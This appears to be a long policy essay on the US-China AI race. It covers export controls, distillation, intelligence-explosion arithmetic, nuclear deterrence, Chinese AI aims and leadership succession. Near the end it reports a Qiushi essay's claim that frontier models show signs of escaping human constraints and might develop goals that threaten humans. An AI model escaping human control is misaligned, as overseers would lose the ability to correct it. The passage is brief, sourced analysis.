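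The H200 decision could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, three million of them would equal about 37 data centers the size of Horinger.

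Smugglers also bring chips into China, but on a smaller scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, slightly more than Horinger's capacity. Chinese companies also reportedly rent American chips abroad.

### How much of the catch-up is copying

American officials increasingly blame distillation for China's progress. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported that month in "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms". The House Homeland Security Committee says the companies used fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where their requests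 came from.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals" (November 2026). They have a point, because American labs use the method too, often to make small versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and opening fake accounts is hard to defend as standard practice.

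People disagree much more about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that answers from a frontier model are an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On this view, cutting off access would do much less damage than Washington hopes.

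The gap in compute spending makes it harder to explain how Chinese labs stay as close as they do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The two Chinese labs must be making up for most of that difference in some other way. Distillation could explain how, because a lab that copies another's model avoids paying for many failed experiments, but so could talented engineers and published research.

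The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does so well in general tests and so badly at hacking. The public versions of American models block many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer answers to copy. But this explanation doesn't fit GLM-5.3 well. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had never released Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.ai probably built much of that skill itself.

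Distillation has likely narrowed the gap by months without accounting for most of the narrowing. The crackdown will provide a better test. If American companies block the fake accounts, the officials were right if Chinese models soon fall further behind, and Beren was right if the gap stays about the same.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Critics of export controls, including some in the chip industry, say the controls push China to build the technology it can no longer buy. There is some evidence for this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started running popular models and are beginning to train them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips". A Huawei executive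 claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, though Huawei benefits if customers believe this.

In January 2026, several leaders of China's AI industry played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' requests on Western hardware at the time. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so China will probably become self-sufficient in running models well before it does in training them.

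Beijing also wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and named chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls have surely added urgency and money, but China would have pursued self-reliance without them.

Controls on Nvidia chips do more to hold back China's AI labs now than controls on lithography machines and memory, but they also give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. The lithography and memory controls do more to hold back China's own chip industry, because they stop Huawei from making enough chips for those customers. Selling H200s while still banning sales of the tools would weaken Huawei's market, as supporters of the sales hope, but it would also give Chinese labs the computing power they lack most.

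So far the controls have slowed China's compute much more than its models. The gap in models narrowed in the years after 2022, even as the largest American data centers pulled further ahead of Horinger. That may mean that controls on chips don't hold back models very much, or that Chinese labs would have caught up without the controls. The second seems more likely, since the labs complain about a shortage of chips, but nobody can observe what they would have built with all the chips they wanted.

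## Whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance

Publicly available American models were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones for most of 2026. A lead of that size could turn into dominance in three ways. AI might speed up AI research so much that China could not catch up, give the United States weapons that China could not defend against, or make the American economy grow so fast that it became far larger than China's.

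In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to merge. The first, which is hard to rule out, is that some possible AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The case for racing rests on a stronger claim, that the United States can build such an AI soon under real-world conditions. Whether that is true depends largely on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

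### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the leader reaches a threshold, such as AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, and its research becomes 40 times as fast. When a follower six months behind reaches the same threshold, the leader has already moved 20 years beyond it, measured at the old pace of progress (0.5 × 40). Twenty years is at the low end of the lead in military technology that Aschenbrenner credits for the coalition's victory in the Gulf War.

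With a tenfold speed-up, the same six months equal only five years of ordinary progress, and with a fourfold speed-up they equal only two. A country would need a two-year head start to get 20 years ahead at the tenfold pace.

The follower also speeds up once it crosses the threshold. If both countries then work at the same pace, the gap stops growing. The follower is still 20 years of ordinary progress behind, but it can now make that progress in six months. If the leader later runs into a limit, such as the laws of physics, the follower reaches the same limit six months afterwards and the lead is gone. A six-month lead is therefore permanent only if the leader uses the time to stop the follower, or if something keeps the follower from ever working as fast.

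### How much AI already speeds up research

AI now does a large share of the work inside the leading labs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

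In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models.

These figures measure how often agents succeed, not how much they speed up research. If all research consisted of such tasks and the agents did their 46 percent instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so the work would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real effect could be smaller, because researchers have to check the results and probably choose tasks that suit the agents. It could be larger if agents run useful experiments that nobody had time for before.

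By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 90 percent of the work, and a fortyfold speed-up requires 97.5 percent. Most of the acceleration would come as AI takes over the last tenth of the work, so a modest speed-up today is a poor guide to what will happen later. But a few tasks that are hard to automate, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, could keep the speed-up far below fortyfold.

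AI algorithms were improving quickly even before agents did much of the research. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year, so a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. This shows that software can improve quickly without more chips, but not how much of the improvement came from AI.

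Fast algorithmic progress also helps the follower if the methods spread. By Segal's figures, China has about a fifth of America's computing power. At a sixfold gain in efficiency per year, about eleven months of progress would make up for that gap. This may be one reason Chinese models stay within months of American ones despite the shortage of chips.

### Whether the process would run away

An intelligence explosion requires improvements in AI to speed up AI research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ones slows it down. Researchers express this balance as a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

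Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on past progress in three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Assuming it rose by the same percentage every month, a follower six months behind would then trail by what would ordinarily be about 3.5 years of progress. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start such an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

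MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see a roughly even chance that such a feedback loop would accelerate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect technology to advance very quickly even without it. They estimate that the amount of research AI can do grows at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent. They calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of that decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. They think AI would supply far more than that, even allowing for slow physical experiments. But a century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace rather than twenty.

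Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that common models make the most explosive kind of growth look too easy to achieve. In an old thought experiment he discusses, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years. Because the AI then runs twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time needed for each round shrinks toward zero. Real rounds involve training a model or making chips, and they probably have a minimum length. If they do, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite.

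The length of a round also affects how much a lead matters. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every round took three months, a six-month lead would be two rounds, and a fortyfold pace would require each round to bring ten years of ordinary progress. Developers can shorten a round by improving a finished model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go. Ord still thinks self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely, but he allows that the gains might quickly fizzle out.

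Skeptics expect the process to stall earlier. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists philosophers, including David Thorstad, who think arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth. Others point to bottlenecks. The easiest to check is computing power, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. It is an open question whether these experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

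If the skeptics are right about computing power, the leader speeds up less, but its advantage in chips matters more. The United States might keep a modest lead as long as it has more chips.

### What stolen models would change

Karl Mueller of RAND suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then rely on espionage and on being better at putting the technology to use. Aschenbrenner's fear of stolen model weights is a more extreme version of this idea.

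How much a stolen model would help the follower depends on how much computing power it has. Suppose a spy copies the leader's model on the day it crosses the threshold, and the follower takes a month to put it to work. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would stay only a month behind. But China has about a fifth as much, so it could run only about a fifth as many AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that speed rises less than in proportion to effort, with 100 times the effort producing roughly 30 times the speed, so a fifth of the effort would produce roughly 30 percent of the speed.

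The table shows how far behind the follower would be six months after the leader crossed the threshold, measured in ordinary progress:

| Speed-up of the leader's research | No theft | Theft, equal computing power | Theft, a fifth of the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 years | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 10 months | 3.8 years |
| 40 times | 20 years | 3.3 years | 15 years |

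Stealing a single model closes only about a quarter of the gap for a country short of chips, and the gap keeps growing afterwards. If the country instead stole the leader's newest model every month and took a month to deploy each one, its models would never be more than two months old, although it could run fewer of them. To make a lead last, the United States would therefore need both good security and an advantage in chips.

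Distillation would help China less in an intelligence explosion than it has so far. It works only if outsiders can use the model, and a lab with an AI that was rapidly improving itself might not offer it to customers.

### From better research to better weapons

A country that wants to use a research lead in war has to turn its designs into working weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years, not counting permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. The country's armed forces then have to learn to use the weapons.

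Suppose the leader needs two years to build the factories for a new weapon and train its forces. That gives the follower two years to notice what is happening, steal the designs or prepare a defense. The delay doesn't in itself shrink a six-month lead, since the follower has to build factories too, but it favors whichever country can build faster. If China could build the same factories and train its forces in 18 months, both countries would have the weapon at the same time. Fearon suspects that AI's greatest military effect will come from making some country's arms industry far more efficient. He thinks that will depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

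Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Fearon agrees that a country able to disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own would have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time, but he is unsure whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides could break into each other's systems, neither would trust its own equipment enough to want to start a war.

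Military superiority also falls short of complete dominance. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political result it wanted. In those wars it was trying to shape how other countries governed themselves, which is harder than destroying their armed forces. A country that only wanted to disarm China would have a more limited goal, but it would have to deal with China's nuclear weapons.

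### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

China can deter a much stronger country as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and could reach the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed how AI might affect this capability in a March 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. They point out that the United States is about 15 times as wealthy as Russia but cannot fully impose its will because Russia can threaten nuclear retaliation.

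AI might weaken this protection in two ways. It could combine data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. Or it could make missile defense nearly perfect, so that it stopped the few missiles that survived. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects both, with automated factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

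Some analyses take it for granted that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the loser completely, with no credible threat of retaliation. Its results therefore aren't evidence that a lead would have this effect.

Fearon doubts that AI could do either of these things reliably. A disarming attack has to succeed against every target at once, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had to destroy 100 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance with each weapon. Even a very intelligent AI would struggle to show a president that it had reached that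 level, because it would have no real attacks to learn from.

Fearon also expects rivals to respond. They could add decoys, move their weapons unpredictably and cut their command systems off from outside networks. A nearly perfect missile shield would push them toward ways of delivering nuclear weapons that the shield didn't cover. He concedes that an AI able to control people's minds might defeat these measures, but thinks it would raise more serious problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

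*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that such measures only buy time, because a country without comparable AI could not strengthen its forces fast enough and would eventually lose its deterrent. This is a serious problem for Fearon's argument if the follower is decades behind, but much less serious if it is a few years behind. The defender also has the easier job, since it only has to keep a few weapons safe and can build decoys without superintelligence. China is more exposed than Russia because its arsenal, though growing, is much smaller.

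AI could make nuclear deterrence more dangerous even if deterrence holds. In *Against racing to AGI*, Rendall and colleagues warn that nuclear powers would have to assume their weapons were at greater risk as AI made them easier to find. They add that even exaggerated fears could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They are also less confident than Fearon that people can judge what superintelligence could do, and compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

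### Whether faster growth would be enough

Faster growth from AI would bring dominance only if the leader could keep its rival from using the same technology. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would "trounce" the rest. If one economy grew at 30 percent a year and another of the same size grew at 3 percent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. But if the second country adopted the technology six months after the first and also grew at 30 percent, it would stay only about 11 percent behind.

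MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more extreme possibility, an "industrial explosion" in which robots build factories that make more robots. In their example, a factory takes two years to build and three quarters of automated factories are producing more factories, so automated industry doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, a six-month head start would make the leader's automated industry only 15 percent larger than its rival's. China also begins with more industry, with 28 percent of the world's manufacturing output compared with America's 17 percent. If AI automated the same share of industry in both countries, the United States would need a head start of about 1.8 years to match China.

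The faster factories can multiply, the more a short lead matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output might eventually double in months or even weeks. If it doubled every two months, a six-month head start would make the leader's automated industry eight times as large as its rival's. They warn that authoritarian countries might grow faster by saving more of their output and ignoring environmental rules, which could shift power away from democracies. The United States could therefore lead in AI research but fall behind in industrial growth.

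Even a country with an enormous economy would not necessarily be able to control a rival with nuclear weapons, as Fearon's example of North Korea shows. The richer country could still outbid its rival for allies, dominate world trade and support a far larger conventional force.

### When a lead lasts, fades or never matters

An American lead would most likely last if research became at least ten times as fast while China remained short of chips and could not keep copying the newest models. China would then fall further behind each year instead of staying six months behind. To turn that lead into dominance, Washington would also have to overcome China's nuclear deterrent, or persuade Beijing to accept American terms before anyone tested whether the deterrent still worked.

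The lead would fade if the speed-up were small or soon hit limits shared by both countries. It would also fade if China stole models regularly, got enough chips, or built factories and weapons faster than the United States. A temporary lead could still be useful, for instance in allowing the safety testing that Amodei wants. Even a long lead might never give the United States control over China if China's nuclear deterrent held, although the lead could still affect markets, alliances and a conventional war over Taiwan.

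A temporary lead now looks much more likely than a permanent one. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, and AI has not yet come close to making research ten times as fast. The best reason to change that judgment would be a sharp and sustained rise in the pace of AI research while American labs were keeping their newest models secure and China was still short of chips.

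## What China's leaders want from AI

How hard China will push to close the American lead depends partly on what its leaders want from AI. Their main aim might be to make China richer, to make it the world's strongest country, or to build superintelligence before anyone else. A government can have one of these aims without the others. For instance, it could seek primacy through shipbuilding and trade, or focus on factory output while one of its companies pursued superintelligence. Chinese official texts give by far the most space to economic strength. They are vaguer about primacy and mention AGI only briefly.

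### What Xi tells the Politburo

Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, are among the most influential texts in Chinese politics. About every six weeks, the Politburo holds a study session where an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi then speaks. Officials across the country treat his remarks as guidance, though the public usually sees only a summary.

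The Politburo has held two collective study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarizes Xi's remarks at the later one. He wanted breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software, so that China could run AI on technology it controlled, and he wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also spoke of how to gain *youshi* in AI. The English translation, "win superiority", suggests a bid for dominance, but the word can simply mean "advantage", and in the same speech Xi told officials to face up to the areas where China was behind.

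In January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries" more generally. According to the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi said companies should take the lead while the state helped with taxes, finance and training, and he talked about long development times and high market risks. A leader planning a Manhattan Project for AI would probably put the state in charge and worry less about the market.

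### The plans officials have to carry out

The State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Ministries and provinces have to write their own plans to match it, so it affects officials' daily work even though it isn't a law. The State Council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though it doesn't explain how to measure this. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out.

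China's legislature approved the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. The plan is the most formal statement of the state's intentions, and it commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase with no deadline. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the term suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that outthinks everyone. Still, the Politburo told officials to pay attention to general AI as early as April 2023.

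In an August 2026 commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, Chen Zhimin lists what the government will work on in AI during the plan: basic theory, chips, cloud platforms, industrial data, open-source software and greener data centers. All of these would make the economy more productive and less dependent on foreign suppliers. They would also help in a race to superintelligence, so we can't conclude from the list alone that China isn't pursuing one.

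### An "equal and orderly multipolar world"

Chinese leaders say they want "an equal and orderly multipolar world" and rarely speak of primacy. Xi and other leaders adopted the phrase at a party conference on foreign policy in December 2023. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained a few months later that "equal" means no country or small group of countries should monopolize world affairs. By this definition, small states are supposed to have a say too. "Orderly", he said, means that all countries should follow the principles of the United Nations Charter.

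Xi applied the idea to AI in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) said AI should be a symphony and not "a solo performance by a single country". He announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. In June, Wang had invited all countries to take part in the organization, Zhao (2026) reported in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*.

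A speech by Xi is among the most authoritative statements of Chinese policy, but he was speaking partly to foreign governments whose support he wanted. The speech is therefore better evidence of how China wants to appear than of what it would do with more power.

China's talk of a multipolar world may be sincere. China has only one formal treaty ally, North Korea, and has shown little wish to take on America's military commitments around the world. A world with several centers of power would give it more trading partners and make it harder for Washington to organize a coalition against it. China's AI program also offers poorer countries something they want. Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that most countries have no frontier lab and have reason to fear exclusion from the AI economy.

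The more suspicious reading is that Beijing wants to weaken American primacy first and decide later what should replace it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China tells DigiChina that WAICO could draw developing countries toward Chinese AI technology, and that the popularity of China's open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on it. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies to govern technology haven't been very successful. The title of Chen's commentary, "China's three paths to leading global AI governance", is hard to reconcile with the idea that China wants no leader.

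China's treatment of the countries that would be its equals in Asia is one test of the two readings. Beijing opposed Japan's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council in 2005 and has never clearly backed India's. It also rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea in a case the Philippines had brought. This suggests that Beijing sincerely opposes a single dominant power in the world but is much less keen on equality in its own region.

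### Doshi's long game and the reply to it

Rush Doshi, who with Kurt Campbell proposed pooling the strength of America's allies, has made the fullest case that China has a long-term plan to displace the United States. For *The Long Game* (2021), Doshi read decades of party documents and compared them with what China did. He divides the strategy into three periods:

- From 1989, after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, China quietly tried to blunt American power. It invested in submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away, and joined regional organizations partly to stop Washington from using them against it.
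- After the financial crisis of 2008 made the United States look weaker, China began to build its own order in Asia, with aircraft carriers, a development bank and loans for infrastructure.
- Since about 2016, after the Brexit vote and Trump's first election, China has expanded this effort to the whole world. Its goal is to replace the United States as the leading state by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic.

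The timing is Doshi's best evidence. Deng Xiaoping advised China to hide its strength and bide its time when the United States was far more powerful. In 2009, a year after the crisis, Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats to "actively accomplish something". Doshi thinks party leaders talk about multipolarity partly to measure how far American power has declined. He says Xi's phrase "great changes unseen in a century" marks the latest period, and Xi used almost the same words in his 2026 AI speech. Doshi also finds Chinese writers arguing that past industrial revolutions decided which country led the world. If China's leaders believe this, even a plan to put AI into factories could be meant to achieve primacy.

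David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan gave perhaps the best scholarly reply in *What Does China Want?* (2025), an article in the journal International Security. They examined about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and studied phrases that Western analysts often quote as proof of Chinese ambition, such as "the East is rising and the West is declining". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry mostly about staying in control at home. In their view, China's foreign aims are limited, have changed little over time, and mainly concern borders, trade and places it regards as its own, including Taiwan.

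Both methods have weaknesses. Party slogans are vague enough to support several readings, and China's economy had grown so fast that the country might have bought aircraft carriers and founded a bank without any grand plan. But a government that did plan to displace the United States would be unlikely to announce it in public speeches, so counting those speeches may miss it. Kang, Wong and Chan argue persuasively that China's territorial claims are old and specific, as does Doshi that its leaders have long wanted to reduce America's ability to pressure them. Neither finding shows that China wants to run the world as the United States did in the 1990s.

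China's AI policy doesn't show whether its leaders fear American pressure or hope to replace American power. A government with either motive would want its own chips, and export controls give it good reason to.

### Where the story of a superintelligence race comes from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, traced the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and found that it comes almost entirely from American companies, officials and researchers, or people linked to them. Transformer's history of the race story draws on a paper he later wrote with three co-authors, *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026).

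The argument also depends on what China has done, because who started a claim doesn't show whether it is true. Transformer reports that, as of spring 2026, the government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which any serious state effort to build AGI would need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the party's thinking as very practical, with its leaders asking what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

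Like Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could become self-fulfilling. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### Laboratories, state money and the army

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has also talked about superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now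 take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Alibaba seems to be an exception.

These companies have had far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that training larger language models alone will achieve it. He thinks AGI will need a body so that it can learn from the physical world. His institute has government support, so some public money does go to AGI research.

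In 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), far more than the 60 billion yuan in a separate AI fund that started in early 2025. Spreading the money over many companies fits the goal of building a complete industry better than the goal of reaching superintelligence first, although the same chips could serve both.

China's leaders also want AI that would help them win a war, perhaps over Taiwan. Chinese officers write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up decisions and directs unmanned weapons, and Xi told the 2022 party congress that China would develop such forces faster. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Many of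 the contracts were for practical things such as autonomous vehicles, maintenance and intelligence analysis, which an army could buy without expecting superintelligence.

### The Qiushi essay and the fear of losing control

Until 2026, one good reason to doubt that China was racing to superintelligence was that its leaders hardly seemed to think about it. They have since begun to talk more about AI that escapes human control, though China's ambassador to the UN had already told the Security Council in 2023 that countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". His statement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging.

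In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known reference to that danger from AI specifically. She said he had raised it about future technologies in general at the January Politburo session. The published summary of that session mentions only "related risks", which shows that such summaries can omit important remarks.

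Arcesati is unsure that Xi means the same thing by "control" as Western safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, the word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests another reason for the change. In Lu's account, Chinese officials treated the dangers of frontier models as remote while China's own models lagged. Now that China's models are close to the frontier, the country has to show it takes the dangers seriously if it wants to lead.

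The strongest warning came on November 16, when Qiushi, the party's main theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

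A signed essay in Qiushi ranks well below a speech by Xi or a State Council plan, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. But Qiushi's editors evidently stood by the passage, because the journal's website repeated it word for word on November 27. Some Chinese readers also use a looser meaning of the term for "intelligence explosion", taking it as a burst of progress.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan proposes remedies much milder than the danger, asking governments to set safety red lines and keep AI under human control, but not asking anyone to slow down. Because the great powers distrust each other, the essay recommends that they first cooperate on less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan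 also blames "individual countries" for using export controls to split the AI industry, an obvious reference to the United States.

A government can fear superintelligence and still race to build it, as some American companies do. The essay may even weaken the case that China isn't racing. If China's leaders come to believe an intelligence explosion is possible, they will also see more clearly what the United States could gain by having one first.

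### What a state-led race would look like

If the Chinese government wanted to reach superintelligence first, it would probably have to change how it treats its AI companies, and some of those changes would be visible from abroad.

| Possible sign | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A national goal of AGI or superintelligence with a deadline | None in the published plans; the five-year plan only promises to "explore" paths to general AI |
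| Most of the best chips in one state project | No concerted move as of spring 2026 |
| Limits on open models | Reports that Beijing was considering them; leading labs still released their models openly |
| Secrecy around researchers and their work | Some travel warnings in 2025; labs still published a good deal |
| Fewer safety rules for the leading labs | Xi called for more rules and better monitoring |

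China's leaders have shifted most clearly on open models. The House committee reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access, which is consistent with press reports that Arcesati mentions. But Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source, and Zhou Li notes in a Chinese commentary from September that the makers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 had all released their full weights.

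Even a ban wouldn't prove that a state-led race had begun. Arcesati thinks Beijing might restrict models because it fears they are unsafe or doesn't want foreigners to learn from them. Schaefer points out that Chinese companies may stop giving their best models away because training has become expensive. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but that doesn't prove a race either, since a government might do it to protect ordinary trade secrets.

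Centralizing computing power would be much stronger evidence, because it would hurt the economic goals that fill China's plans. Advanced chips are so scarce that a single huge project would have to take them from Alibaba, ByteDance and the other companies that run AI for factories, shops and hospitals. Officials could hide the project's purpose, but those companies' customers would notice a sudden drop in the computing power available to rent.

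## How a change of leader in China could alter the course

China's AI policy follows Xi Jinping's priorities, but he has named no successor and will be 74 at the next party congress, the five-yearly meeting where the Communist Party renews its top leadership. A new leader might be easier for Washington to deal with, but Xi's departure might also lead to a power struggle in a country with nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Which is more likely depends on when and how he leaves, and on how much one person can change.

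### From Mao to Xi

Mao Zedong led the People's Republic from its founding in 1949 until he died in September 1976. Within a month, his last chosen heir, Hua Guofeng, joined with senior military and security officials to arrest the Gang of Four, a group of radicals that included Mao's widow. Hua held all the top titles, but by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had more influence.

Deng never formally led the party. His power came from his standing as a revolutionary veteran and, from 1981, his post as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He turned against two party leaders he had picked. During the Tiananmen crisis of 1989, he and other elders chose Jiang Zemin, the party chief of Shanghai, as the next leader. Three years later Deng helped choose Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao.

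| Heir | Chosen by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Shaoqi | Mao | Fell in the Cultural Revolution and died in custody in 1969 |
| Lin Biao | Mao | Died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing after an alleged coup plot |
| Hua Guofeng | Mao | Took over in 1976 but lost the party leadership in 1981 |
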